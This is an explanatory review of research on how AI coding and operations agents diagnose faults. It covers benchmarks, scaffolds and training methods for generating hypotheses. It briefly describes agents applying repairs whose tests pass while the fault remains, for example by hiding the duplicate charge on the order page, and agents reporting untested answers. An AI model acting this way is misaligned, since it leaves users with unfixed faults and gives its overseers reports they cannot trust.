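Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order. This symptom has at least two possible causes. The customer may have clicked "Pay" twice, so the browser sent two orders, or the payment company may have replied slowly, so the shop's server treated the first charge as failed and tried again. An engineer can check the server's log, where a double click would leave two orders and a retry would leave one order with two payment requests, and then fix the code responsible. Tracing a failure back to the fault that started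 it is called root cause analysis.

Suppose an online shop charges a customer twice because its software retries the payment when the payment company replies slowly, but an agent blames double clicks. The agent disables the button after the first click, makes a test purchase and sees a single charge. The test would also have passed before the repair, because the payment company happened to reply quickly. The agent could have discovered this by running the same test on the old code.

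A test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards is better evidence, but the diagnosis can still be wrong, because the repair may remove the consequence the test checks without removing the fault. For example, an agent that blames a display error might slow down the payment company's replies, see two charges on the order page, and change the page to list only one charge per order. If its test only reads the order page, the test will pass while the customer still pays twice.

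### Narrowing the search too early

Many coding benchmarks grade only the repair, by running tests. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades the diagnosis. It contains 120 past bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers, such as large databases. An agent received the original bug report, any accompanying logs, and the code from before the fix, and had to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people had marked the correct blocks for each bug, guided by the developers' eventual fix. The typical block was only four lines long.

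The main score is the share of the marked blocks that an agent identifies. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 72.6%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.8%. GPT-6 Astra identified 86.1% of the right files, so it sometimes found the file but missed the faulty lines. It also named an average of 3.3 blocks per bug, fewer than half of them correct.

Results depended heavily on the bug report. Most reports had no usable stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed). GPT-6 Astra reached 94.8% of the marked blocks for reports in this group that named a faulty function, but only 65.6% for those that named no faulty function, file or class.

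Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents have "tunnel vision", settling early on a plausible part of the code and seldom looking elsewhere. To measure this, they counted the runs whose final diagnosis named neither of the first two source files the agent opened, and found only 26 of 124 (21.0%).

That figure is weak evidence of tunnel vision, because an agent that opens the right file first has no reason to leave it. The paper's counts imply that agents succeeded in 71 of the 98 runs in which they blamed a file they had opened at the start, but in only 9 of the other 26. Staying with an early file was usually right, though easier bugs would also produce this pattern. The rate at which agents recovered after starting with the wrong files would be better evidence, but it can't be worked out from these counts.

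The problem is clearer in individual runs. One bug comes from ZooKeeper, a program that keeps a group of servers in agreement about shared data. A change takes effect once a majority of the servers, called a quorum, has accepted it. In the bug report, the leading server, C, writes a change to its disk, but servers A and B restart before receiving it. A and B then form a new quorum without the change. When C later restarts, it replays the change from its disk and has data that A and B don't.

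The bug report is mostly about quorums and leader elections, and ZooKeeper's code has a directory called "quorum", so agents often started there. The main cause was in the parent directory, in the function that shuts a server down. To shorten interruptions, the developers had made servers keep their in-memory copy of the data through a restart, and that copy could differ from the log on disk.

In one attempt, GPT-5.3-Codex searched for terms from the report, read the code that synchronises the servers, and blamed that code. In another, it began with similar searches but also looked for "clear" and "shutdown", opened the shutdown function, and found the faulty block. The model could think of the right explanation, but whether it did depended on what it searched for. The quorum directory was also partly the right place to look, because one of the paper's two versions of the answer for this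 bug marks a second block there.

GPT-6 Astra attempted each bug three times, and most of its failures were on bugs it got wrong every time. Even if a perfect judge had picked the best attempt at each bug, the model's score would have risen only from 72.6% to 76.5%.

### Bugs that nobody has reported

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and fix a bug without a report describing its symptom. It uses 200 open-source web applications, each with one real bug. The agent gets a single sentence, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership," and can read the code and use the running application in a browser. A separate agent then tests the repaired application as a user would. The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in the Cursor scaffold, passed 59.0% of the tasks.

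A language model also read the runs of 14 agents to find out how far each one got. The last column of the table is calculated from the averages in the middle column.

| Stage | Share of all runs | Share of runs that passed the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the feature with the bug | 75.4% | – |
| Identified the faulty behaviour | 50.0% | 66% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 43.8% | 88% |
| Passed the test for the bug | 41.0% | 94% |
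| Also kept nearby features working | 40.8% | over 99% |

In half of the runs, the agent never identified the symptom. Peirce's schema for abduction starts from a surprising fact, and these agents had none to explain. An agent recognised the symptom but failed to diagnose its cause in only about six runs out of 100. When Yao and colleagues described the bug in the request, all five agents they tried passed about 96% of the tasks, compared with 35.0% to 51.5% without the description.

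Some agents never performed the steps that trigger the bug, while others triggered it and didn't recognise it. In Focalboard, a project management tool, a board shared with another user should appear in that user's sidebar. It doesn't, because the program records the new member without adding the board to their sidebar. Yao and colleagues examined four agents that all reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognised the bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other problems without comment. Claude Opus 5 found that the project's unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code, expected no change to the sidebar, and concluded that the developers had intended this behaviour. The tests contained the same mistake as the program, so passing them was no evidence that the program was right.

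Agents rarely tested in the browser unless the request told them to. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser in 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6. The instruction raised GLM 5.3's pass rate from 31.5% to 43.5%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's only from 39.5% to 42.0%. An agent that uses the browser can still fail if it tries the wrong actions or overlooks the result.

The high success rate at diagnosis probably doesn't carry over to harder systems. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose bugs that are obvious once someone sees them, and fixing the Focalboard bug took a single function call. In a distributed system, a symptom may appear several components away from its cause.

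### The right file and the wrong repair

A short fix isn't always easy to find. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved, and 12 of those needed changes to only one file and at most ten lines. For each of the 12, the researchers compared the best agents' attempts with the developers' fix. The agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases. The researchers attribute ten of the failures to poor judgement about which part of the program should change. In the other two, the agent abandoned a correct fix or didn't know the right formatting commands.

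One of the ten involves matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for display and keeps the original value separately. When a user saved the figure as a Python object, the program stored the doubled value, and loading the figure doubled that value again. Repeated saving and reloading raised the resolution from 200 to 400 to 800 dots per inch.

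Doubling the resolution for display was normal behaviour, and the mistake was to save the doubled value. The developers' three-line fix restores the original value just before saving. The best agent worked for 61 steps, opened the right file and understood that the resolution was doubling, but then edited four other files to stop the doubling on screen. Its abduction failed only partly, because it had explained most of what was going wrong.

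Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the agents' fixes for these tasks passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's. An agent usually bases its test on its own diagnosis, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the test can be wrong in the same way. But the benchmark's tests may sometimes be at fault. Yao and colleagues point out that hidden unit tests can reject valid repairs that take a different approach. Such tests are likely to be found among the tasks that every agent failed. The agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study also used models no newer than Claude Opus 4.5, so stronger models may since have solved some of the 12 tasks.

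### Components that the agent never examined

Cloud services consist of many small programs that call one another, and a fault in one can raise alarms in several others. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on such faults in 48,000 runs. The researchers made the task easier than real work by converting the raw data into alerts and supplying a map of the system. Each model gave three ranked explanations, each naming a component and a type of fault. Even so, the best model, Qwen 3 32B, included the right explanation in at most 36% of runs on the simpler of two systems and 9% on the other.

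The researchers sorted the errors in the models' reasoning into 16 kinds, and GPT-5 labelled 3,073 runs accordingly. Four kinds best predicted a wrong answer:

- anchoring on one hypothesis
- stalling, in which it repeats its plans or reasoning without progress
- arbitrary selection of evidence, in which it picks out some alerts without a systematic reason
- failure to update, in which it keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts

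When one of these errors was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower. The errors may not have caused the whole drop, since a difficult fault could make a model both stall and answer wrongly. Only anchoring suggests a missing hypothesis, and even an anchored model may have produced the right explanation without pursuing it. The six models are old and mostly small.

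Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, found that many agents investigating simulated cloud failures never looked at the faulty component, although the system's dependency map connected it to the symptom. The agents often lacked the evidence they needed because they had never requested it. They seldom ignored decisive evidence once they had it, unlike the scientific agents that left many of their results unused.

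Their remedy is a scaffold that takes control of the search away from the model. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary program lists the components that raised alerts or had recently changed.
2. It takes one component from the list, gathers that component's logs and measurements, and asks the model whether it is the origin of the failure, a symptom of something else, healthy or still unclear. The model can also suggest other components to examine.
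3. If the model changes its verdict on a component, the program informs the neighbouring components' files and puts those components back on the list.
4. When the list is empty or the budget runs out, the program reports the origins that no other origin explains.

Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a shop whose database runs out of memory during a flash sale. The alert comes from the gateway, and the model follows the failed requests from there to the database. Because running out of memory is a common fault, the model first labels the database as the origin. When it examines the database again, it notices that incoming traffic is 30% above normal and changes the label to "symptom". That change sends the search back up the chain to the sale. Restarting the database would have helped only until its memory filled up again.

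The next table shows how much of the true cause each model identified across 35 scenarios, counting only what it got right in at least two of three runs. In the second condition, the ordinary agent received the method as written instructions and carried it out itself. The third condition used the program to guide the search but didn't send verdicts between neighbours.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Method as instructions | Guided search only | Full method |
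|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 2.9% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | – | 74.3% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 0.0% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 94.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the guided search. Sending revised verdicts to neighbours added another 6 to 14 points, so not revising verdicts was a smaller problem for the agents than not looking in the first place. The written instructions made performance worse, apparently because the agents couldn't keep track of the search and reason about the evidence at the same time.

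The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search order, because the program also delivered a prepared bundle of evidence for every component it visited, while the ordinary agent got the same bundles only if it chose to request them. The method also needs at least a partial map of what depends on what. Cloud engineers usually have one, but one may not be available to a general-purpose scaffold for tracking hypotheses.

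### Two very different scores on the same benchmark

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings of 754 faults in two cloud applications, so that every agent can investigate the same failures. There are 57 types of fault, such as a wrong port number or a full storage quota. An agent can query the recorded system for up to 20 steps and must then name both the faulty component and the type of fault. GLM-5.1 did best in one application, getting both right in 78% of cases, and GPT-5 did best in the other, with 68%. When Salimi and colleagues included the benchmark in AbductionBench, their best model scored only 10%.

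Differences between the models tested can't explain the gap, because although the two studies mostly tested different models, both included Qwen 3.5 27B. It scored 72% and 56% on the two applications in Wang and colleagues' study, and at most 10% in AbductionBench. Chance can't explain the gap either. Salimi and colleagues used only 50 cases, with one attempt at each, but a model that is right 56% of the time would get about 28 of them right and would almost never get five or fewer. An unusually hard sample could lower the score, but in Wang and colleagues' study Qwen 3.5 27B still solved 41% of the hardest group of faults in one application, though only 11% in the other.

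The settings are a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues gave the agents lists of the permitted components and fault types, so an agent had to select the right labels. Salimi and colleagues had agents write their own answers, and another language model graded the fault type. An agent that writes "the service is unreachable" when the fault is a wrong port number gets no credit, because it has described a symptom. With the list, it would have been reminded to check the port.

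Salimi and colleagues also turned off built-in reasoning where possible, as in their cyberattack cases. Wang and colleagues used ReAct, a common scaffold in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from missing hypotheses, the lack of reasoning or the marking. Running Qwen 3.5 27B on the same 50 cases with and without the lists, and changing nothing else, would measure the effect of the lists.

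The higher scores include some correct answers that the agents hadn't fully tested. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the evidence for it in 33.1% of cases in the first application and 29.4% in the second. Wang and colleagues checked 100 such runs from three models. In 73 of them, the agent stopped at an error message that suggested the answer and never confirmed the underlying fault. In another 22, it guessed although other faults still fitted what it had seen. In both groups, the agent had the right hypothesis but didn't finish testing it. In the remaining five, it had found a valid route that the benchmark didn't recognise. An engineer can't tell an untested correct answer from an equally confident wrong one.

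### How many of these failures are missing hypotheses?

The clearest cases of a missing hypothesis involve the shutdown function in the unsuccessful ZooKeeper attempt and the cloud components that agents never examined. In both cases, the agent hadn't seen the code or logs that would have suggested the right explanation. A wider search probably would have helped, but asking for more ideas about the same evidence might not have. Most failures in SWEeper-Bench came earlier, because the agent didn't run the revealing test or didn't recognise its result. The matplotlib agent understood the doubling but misjudged where to fix it. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, the right fault type was always on the list, so their agents erred in search, testing or selection.

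Jiang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses that had reached none of the marked code. Nine rested on a wrong hypothesis, seven were incomplete, and four explained the failure correctly but blamed a different place where a repair was plausible. For the nine with a wrong hypothesis, the final answers don't show whether the agent never thought of the right one or considered it and dropped it.

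A small experiment by the same group comes closer to separating the causes. The group asked an agent to repair six bugs, with three attempts at each bug under each condition. The agent edited the code marked as the cause of the failure in 2 of 18 attempts without a diagnosis, in none with a wrong diagnosis, and in 9 with a good one. A good diagnosis helped, so the lack of one was part of the problem. But in half of the attempts with a good diagnosis, the agent still didn't edit that code.

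## Do prompts and agent scaffolds make models consider more explanations?

People who use an agent usually can't retrain its model, but they can change the prompt or the scaffold. Some prompts make models give longer and more varied lists of answers, though researchers have mostly shown this for stories, jokes and simple questions rather than for explanations of evidence. The scaffolds with the largest gains in diagnosis mainly help agents test explanations and choose among them.

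### Asking for several answers at once

The simplest way to get more explanations is to ask for more than one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, developed a version of this in which the model also states how probable each answer is:

1. The prompt asks for five answers with a probability for each, and tells the model to sample them at random. It can also restrict the model to answers with a probability below 10%.
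2. A program repeats the request until it has enough answers, so 30 answers take six requests.
3. The program keeps all the answers, or draws one of them if the task needs only one.

The method is a response to mode collapse, which Zhang and colleagues trace partly to the people whose ratings developers use in training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical text more helpful. Training on such ratings exaggerates the model's existing preferences. Among equally good answers,

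probability after training ∝ (probability before training)^γ, with γ greater than 1.

Suppose two explanations fit equally well, but before training a model blames the Wi-Fi four times as often as the clock. If γ is 2, training squares that ratio, so the model then blames the Wi-Fi 16 times as often as the clock. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for one answer produces the most typical one, while asking for several answers with probabilities produces a range closer to what the model learned before this training.

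In creative writing, verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for the same total number one at a time. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, the average rating was 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with a plain request for five answers and 3.01 when the request also asked for probabilities, so nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, the plain list hardly helped, raising the average from 2.74 to 2.76, but asking for probabilities too raised it to 3.06.

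The task closest to generating explanations in the verbalized sampling experiments was a set of 40 questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state". Verbalized sampling produced more of the right answers than the other prompts did, and very few wrong ones. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that on such simple questions, a plain request for all the answers worked at least as well. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

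Asking for probabilities can also increase error. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), models gave several estimates of a number, with or without a weight for each. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Using the weights to average the estimates made almost no difference, so the increase came from asking for them.

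Naming states requires only memory, but an explanation must also fit the evidence. Zhang and colleagues mention hypothesis generation only as a possible use of their method. The closest test on explanations is in HypoSpace, where asking models for rules one level of complexity at a time slightly lowered the average share of valid rules they found.

### Considering the opposite

Another kind of prompt asks the model to doubt its answer. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT-4o that question after it had answered, in the hope that it would give evidence against its own answer. The examples are demonstrations and don't measure whether the question makes answers more accurate.

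*Failing to Falsify* makes a proper comparison in its version of Wason's number game, using two instructions that help people with the task. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and reverse it, so after 2, 4, 6 it might try 6, 4, 2. "Dual goal" calls triples that fit the rule DAX and those that don't MED, and asks the model to find the rule for each.

The reported average rose from 42% of rules found to 56%, which matches the results for the six models that reasoned before answering. By the paper's figures, the five models that answered directly found an average of 19% of the rules with the ordinary prompt, 25% with "think in opposites" and only 13% with "dual goal".

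Every model had the same number of turns, but most of the reasoning models wrote more per turn with the new instructions, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. It can't easily explain all of it, because QwQ-32B rose from 50% to 59% with "think in opposites" while writing about a sixth less per turn, and Qwen3-14B rose from 34% to 58% with "dual goal" while writing almost the same amount.

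The instructions probably help by getting the model to test more cases that break its current rule, which can expose a rule that is too narrow. "Think in opposites" also helped reasoning models work out which objects switch on a machine, raising their average success from 52% to 62%. In both games, tests carry no penalty and always give correct results, which is seldom true in real diagnosis.

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies a related idea to medicine. A model proposes three diagnoses, and agents then examine what would follow if the findings that favour one diagnosis were absent, weaker or different. This can expose a poorly supported diagnosis, but it compares only diseases the model has already proposed.

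### Letting several models propose

If three models each independently overlook the clock 60% of the time, all three will overlook it only 22% of the time. If they always overlook it in the same cases, the figure stays at 60%. Language models are probably somewhere in between, because earlier research noted in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) found that different models give similar answers to the same prompt.

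Many multi-agent systems use the same model for every agent. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a group of specialists, all running GPT-5.1 and reasoning step by step. The group named the exact cause of 34.0% of 150 computer failures, compared with 26.7% for the single agent. On 138 medical cases, the group did slightly worse, at 23.2% against 24.6%. Each specialist could look up three pieces of evidence, while the single agent could look up five, and the group cost about twice as much. The specialists also divided the evidence among themselves, so the comparison doesn't test whether having agents propose hypotheses separately produces better ones.

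### What a longer list costs

Each added explanation may be the true one, but most will be false, and the agent has to test them or choose without testing. Suppose a test always confirms the true explanation and confirms a false one with probability *f*. If the agent tests all *n* explanations on its list and picks at random among those that pass, its chance of picking the true one, when it is on the list, is

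[1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ] / (*nf*).

Suppose a list of five explanations contains the correct one 60% of the time, and a list of 20 contains it 80% of the time. If tests wrongly confirm 5% of false explanations, the agent is right 54% of the time with the short list and 51% with the long one. If tests wrongly confirm only 1%, it is right 59% of the time with the short list and 73% with the long one. The long list takes four times as many tests in either case.

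The value of more hypotheses depends on how well the agent can test them. An agent that can only judge explanations by how plausible they sound may do better with a short list.

### Guessing and revising in rule puzzles

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IDEA*, built a scaffold around Peirce's three kinds of inference:

1. Abduction: the model writes a first hypothesis from what it has seen.
2. Deduction: it plans how to test or use that hypothesis.
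3. It acts, and the scaffold records the result.
4. Induction: the model can revise the hypothesis, after which it makes a new plan, or it can act again.

They tested it on RULEARN, a set of 300 puzzles with hidden rules. In the escape room puzzles, for example, each digit of a door code is the number of watercolour, oil or acrylic paintings in a certain colour. The ordinary agent used the ReAct scaffold and didn't have to write down a hypothesis or a plan. Another version received the rule and only had to apply it. The table shows the share of puzzles solved by GPT-4o and by people, who had to discover the rules themselves.

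| Puzzle | Ordinary agent | IDEA | Agent given the rule | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a function's coefficients | 62% | 73% | 77% | 66% |
| Escape room | 45% | 51% | 91% | 56% |
| Combine strings in a "reactor" | 23% | 27% | 30% | 68% |

Not knowing the rule hurt GPT-4o most in the escape room, where supplying it doubled the success rate, a gain of 46 points. IDEA raised the rate by only six points. In the reactor puzzles, GPT-4o usually failed even when given the rule, so better hypotheses could have helped very little.

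IDEA keeps one current hypothesis and replaces it, so it doesn't lengthen the list of explanations being considered. GPT-4o's first guess was right about 30% of the time, more often than people's. But people improved their hypothesis in 40% of their revisions, a much higher rate than the models'. IDEA agents repeated 30% fewer actions, which suggests that much of IDEA's gain came from planning better tests. They also used more computation, since He et al. limited every agent to 15 actions but didn't count IDEA's extra calls for hypotheses and plans.

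### Going back when a broad explanation fails

Luo and colleagues designed Graph of States for agents that stay with a wrong explanation or stop at a vague one. The scaffold keeps a graph of symptoms, evidence and hypotheses, with links that show which evidence supports or contradicts each hypothesis. Hypotheses have levels, from broad to specific. The search then works as follows:

1. The model proposes broad hypotheses and gives each a confidence score.
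2. The scaffold selects the highest-scoring hypothesis at the current level, and the specialists look for evidence about it.
3. The model updates the graph and the scores.
4. If the leading hypothesis is far enough ahead and has enough supporting evidence, the model either reports it or, if it is still too broad, proposes more specific versions.
5. If new evidence puts a rival ahead of a broad hypothesis that the search has already built on, the scaffold returns to that level and deletes everything below it.

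In one incident, the leading hypothesis was that a computer's file system had become read-only, which was true but only a symptom. The specialists found error messages showing damage to the file system's internal records, and the scaffold switched to that more specific cause.

The next table compares the scaffold with three of the eight competing methods, all using GPT-5.1. "Close" includes exact answers and related ones. A person with clinical experience judged the medical answers, and a language model judged the others.

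| Method | Failures: exact | Failures: close | Cost per failure | Medicine: exact | Medicine: close | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, step by step | 26.7% | 81.3% | $0.03 | 24.6% | 48.6% | $0.03 |
| Specialists, step by step | 34.0% | 82.7% | $0.05 | 23.2% | 50.7% | $0.07 |
| Specialists, broad search | 28.0% | 86.7% | $0.94 | 26.1% | 65.9% | $0.73 |
| Graph of States | 70.7% | 88.0% | $0.10 | 39.9% | 79.0% | $0.12 |

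For the computer failures, all the methods usually found the right area, but Graph of States more often went on to find the specific cause. It may have considered new hypotheses in doing so, but only within an area that the other agents had also found. In medicine, it also found the right area more often. More computation alone doesn't explain these results, because the broad search used six to nine times as much and did worse.

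Some of Graph of States' 37-point lead over the best rival on computer failures may, however, come from how the work was divided. Its experts covered Linux, networks and databases, while the rival groups' experts covered components such as memory and disks, and each could see only the data for their own component. In the medical comparison, where the groups had the same specialists, the lead was 14 points.

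When Luo and colleagues removed either the graph or the rules for moving between levels from the scaffold, exact diagnoses fell from 31.9% to 12.3%, as marked by the language model. That is well below the plain single agent's 21.0%, so the parts evidently depend on each other. The drops therefore don't show how much the graph or the rules would add to an ordinary agent.

### Making every hypothesis reach a verdict

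The agent that listed the laptop's clock as a possible explanation but never printed the date needs something to stop it from forgetting the hypothesis. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes a scaffold for this called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent register with a probability and a testable prediction. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence and certifying that the evidence is sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or above and as refuted only at 20% or below. If it can't test a hypothesis further, it must set it aside and give a reason. It can refine or merge hypotheses only after it has evidence about them.

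Takahara and Mizoguchi had GPT-5.5 investigate why a simulation favoured certain crystal structures. In one run, the agent registered 16 hypotheses and settled or set aside every one. They compared three such runs with three runs of an agent that used the same model and simulation tools but made plans instead of keeping a register of hypotheses. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests, stated few hypotheses and never explicitly updated a belief.

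Some of this contrast follows from the design. The agent with the register had a tool for recording belief updates and instructions to manage hypotheses. The planning agent may have changed its mind without writing down a probability. The study didn't compare how often the two agents were right, and the agents stopped under different rules, so it doesn't show that the register led to better explanations or better use of the same budget.

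The agent also assigns the probabilities itself and judges its own evidence. Across three research questions, it never rejected a hypothesis that it had initially rated above 70%. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that these hypotheses may have deserved their ratings, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough. The register at least lets a person check which tests the agent ran.

### One investigation for each suspect

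An agent that follows one lead through a large program may never return to the others. CogniGent, a bug-finding system from Samir and Rahman (2026), in *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition*, gives each promising lead its own agent:

1. A text search finds about 100 pieces of code that resemble the bug report, and a small model reduces them to about ten.
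2. A larger model writes a hypothesis about how each piece could cause the bug, and the system keeps those with medium or high confidence.
3. A separate agent investigates each hypothesis. It can follow the code into the functions it calls, and turns back when a path looks less promising.
4. Another agent scores how well the evidence supports each hypothesis, and the system ranks the code accordingly.

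One bug was in HBase, a large database. When HBase fails to restore a table, it returns to a safety copy, which it should then delete. The function contained the deletion command, but after returning to the safety copy it exited with an error before reaching that command. CogniGent ranked the faulty function first, while a plain text search ranked it 87th.

On 591 bug reports, CogniGent ranked a faulty function first in 22.7% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the text search. But it ranked one in the top ten in only 28.9% of cases, compared with 24.6%. So most of the improvement came from better ranking of candidates that a simple search could already find. In about 71% of cases, no faulty function reached the top ten, and investigating those ten more carefully can't help unless the faulty code is connected to them.

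CogniGent's lead over LocAgent, another agent that explores code, was smaller. LocAgent ranked a faulty function first in 19.7% of cases, and the two agents were almost equally likely to rank one in the top five. Samir and Rahman compare the accuracy of CogniGent and other methods but not how much computation each used, so some of CogniGent's lead may come from extra computation. Removing CogniGent's separate investigations lowered its average ranking score for functions from 0.226 to 0.183, the largest drop from removing any one part.

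### How much depends on the model?

These gains don't conflict with the 1.5% that Ríos-García and colleagues attributed to the choice of scaffold, because both of their scaffolds left the search to the model. Graph of States decides which hypothesis the agent investigates and when it must backtrack. With the same model, it exactly diagnosed more than twice the share of computer failures that the specialists did.

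A scaffold helps only if the model can use it. IDEA raised Llama 3 70B's success rate from 20% to 29% but did not help the much smaller Gemma 7B. Under the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, while GPT-4.1 proposed only 4.0 with the same instructions and tools. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran calculations but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses.

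Stronger models may also have less to gain. In Jha and colleagues' study of cloud failures, the guided search helped Gemini 3 Flash, which performed best without it, much less than it helped the other models. The models in the IDEA and CogniGent studies are much weaker than today's best, so their gains may not carry over to current agents.

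## Does training make models consider more explanations?

A scaffold can only work with the explanations its model tends to produce, but training can change which ones those are. Much current training narrows the range, because it rewards a model for giving one correct answer. Researchers have tried rewarding sets of answers instead, or giving extra reward for rare correct answers, and the resulting models list more valid answers. It is less clear whether this training lets models find explanations they could not find before.

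### How rewarding one answer narrows a model

In reinforcement learning, a model answers each training problem several times and a program scores the answers. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored better than the model's average. Developers rely on this method for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

Suppose some patients have a fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen. Two thirds have appendicitis, one third have a kidney stone, and their records are otherwise indistinguishable. A model that always answers "appendicitis" will be right 67% of the time, while one that gives each diagnosis as often as it is true will be right 56% (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓). Rewarding the correct answer therefore teaches the model never to mention the kidney stone.

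Accepting both diagnoses as correct doesn't fully solve the problem, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, showed. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of answer *i*, and let its advantage *a*ᵢ be its reward minus the model's average reward. In an idealised version of training, the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

d/d*t* ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) = *p*₁*a*₁ − *p*₂*a*₂.

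If both answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward equals the model's accuracy, and the rate is (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(1 − accuracy). As long as the model makes mistakes, the more common of the two answers becomes more likely relative to the other, because the model produces it more often and so training reinforces it more often.

Suppose the model starts with 40% on appendicitis, 20% on a kidney stone and 40% on a wrong diagnosis, and the first two are both accepted as correct. Solving the equations gives 69% for appendicitis and 21% for a kidney stone when accuracy reaches 90%, and 88% and 11% when it reaches 99%. At 99% accuracy, the model rarely gives the wrong diagnosis, but it also gives a kidney stone about half as often as it did at the start.

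A large enough bonus for varied answers can prevent this collapse, because it changes what the training aims for and lets equally good answers keep equal shares. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the collapse inevitable even with a bonus, but in their experiments the bonus often failed. In one, a program moved across a grid to either of two equally rewarded endpoints, with 35 routes to one and seven to the other. It found both early on, but ended up going to the one with 35 routes nearly every time. By analogy, a model may come to favour an explanation just because many lines of reasoning lead to it.

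*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* measured how training narrows the range of answers a model gives to problems with several correct solutions. The study trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three algorithms on five kinds of task, and its correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 comparisons. With one of the algorithms, the number of Python problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 before training to 22 after.

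### Rewarding a set of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, changed what the reward counts. In their method, Multi-Answer RL, the model reasons once and then writes K different answers, *a*₁ to *a*_K. If Y is the set of correct answers and **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σᵢ **1**[*a*ᵢ ∈ Y].

The model earns a point for every correct answer, but it gets nothing if two of its answers are the same, which discourages repetition. When only one answer is correct, the model earns a point if that answer is anywhere in its set. This is called a pass@k reward, after the common measure of the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

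In a second version, the model also gives each answer a confidence *q*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the reward includes a penalty for confidence that doesn't match the result:

R = Σᵢ **1**[*a*ᵢ ∈ Y] − (1/K) Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − **1**[*a*ᵢ ∈ Y])².

One test patient was a 61-year-old man with a fever who was coughing up blood. The model trained with this reward answered pulmonary embolism (0.45), pneumonia (0.35) and tuberculosis (0.20). Only pneumonia and tuberculosis were on the list of accepted diagnoses, so the reward for this answer would be 2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3, or about 1.58.

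Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, another small model, with K set to three. They tested it on the DDXPlus medical cases and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The table gives the results for the version without confidences. "Correct per set" is the average number of different correct answers among the three in each set.

| Training | Request | Diagnosis: correct per set | Diagnosis: first answer right | Coding: correct per set | Coding: first answer right |
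|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three answers at once | 0.31 | 24% | 0.91 | 34% |
| One answer | One answer, three times | 0.62 | 50% | 0.98 | 29% |
| One answer | Three answers at once | 0.67 | 42% | 0.95 | 35% |
| Three answers | Three answers at once | 0.79 | 42% | 1.35 | 49% |

The paper's formula defines coverage as the share of the three answers that are correct, but a count makes more sense. Under the formula, 79% of the answers in the medical sets would be correct. Since only 42% of first answers were, the second and third answers would have to be right more than 97% of the time.

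In diagnosis, coverage rose from 0.62 to 0.79 while first-answer accuracy fell from 50% to 42%. The third row separates the effect of training on sets from the effect of asking for several answers. Asking the model trained on single answers for three at once lowered its accuracy to 42% and raised its coverage by 0.05. Training on sets raised coverage by another 0.12 and didn't lower accuracy further. In the version with confidences, asking for three answers lowered accuracy much more, from 55% to 32%, and training on sets raised it back to 43%.

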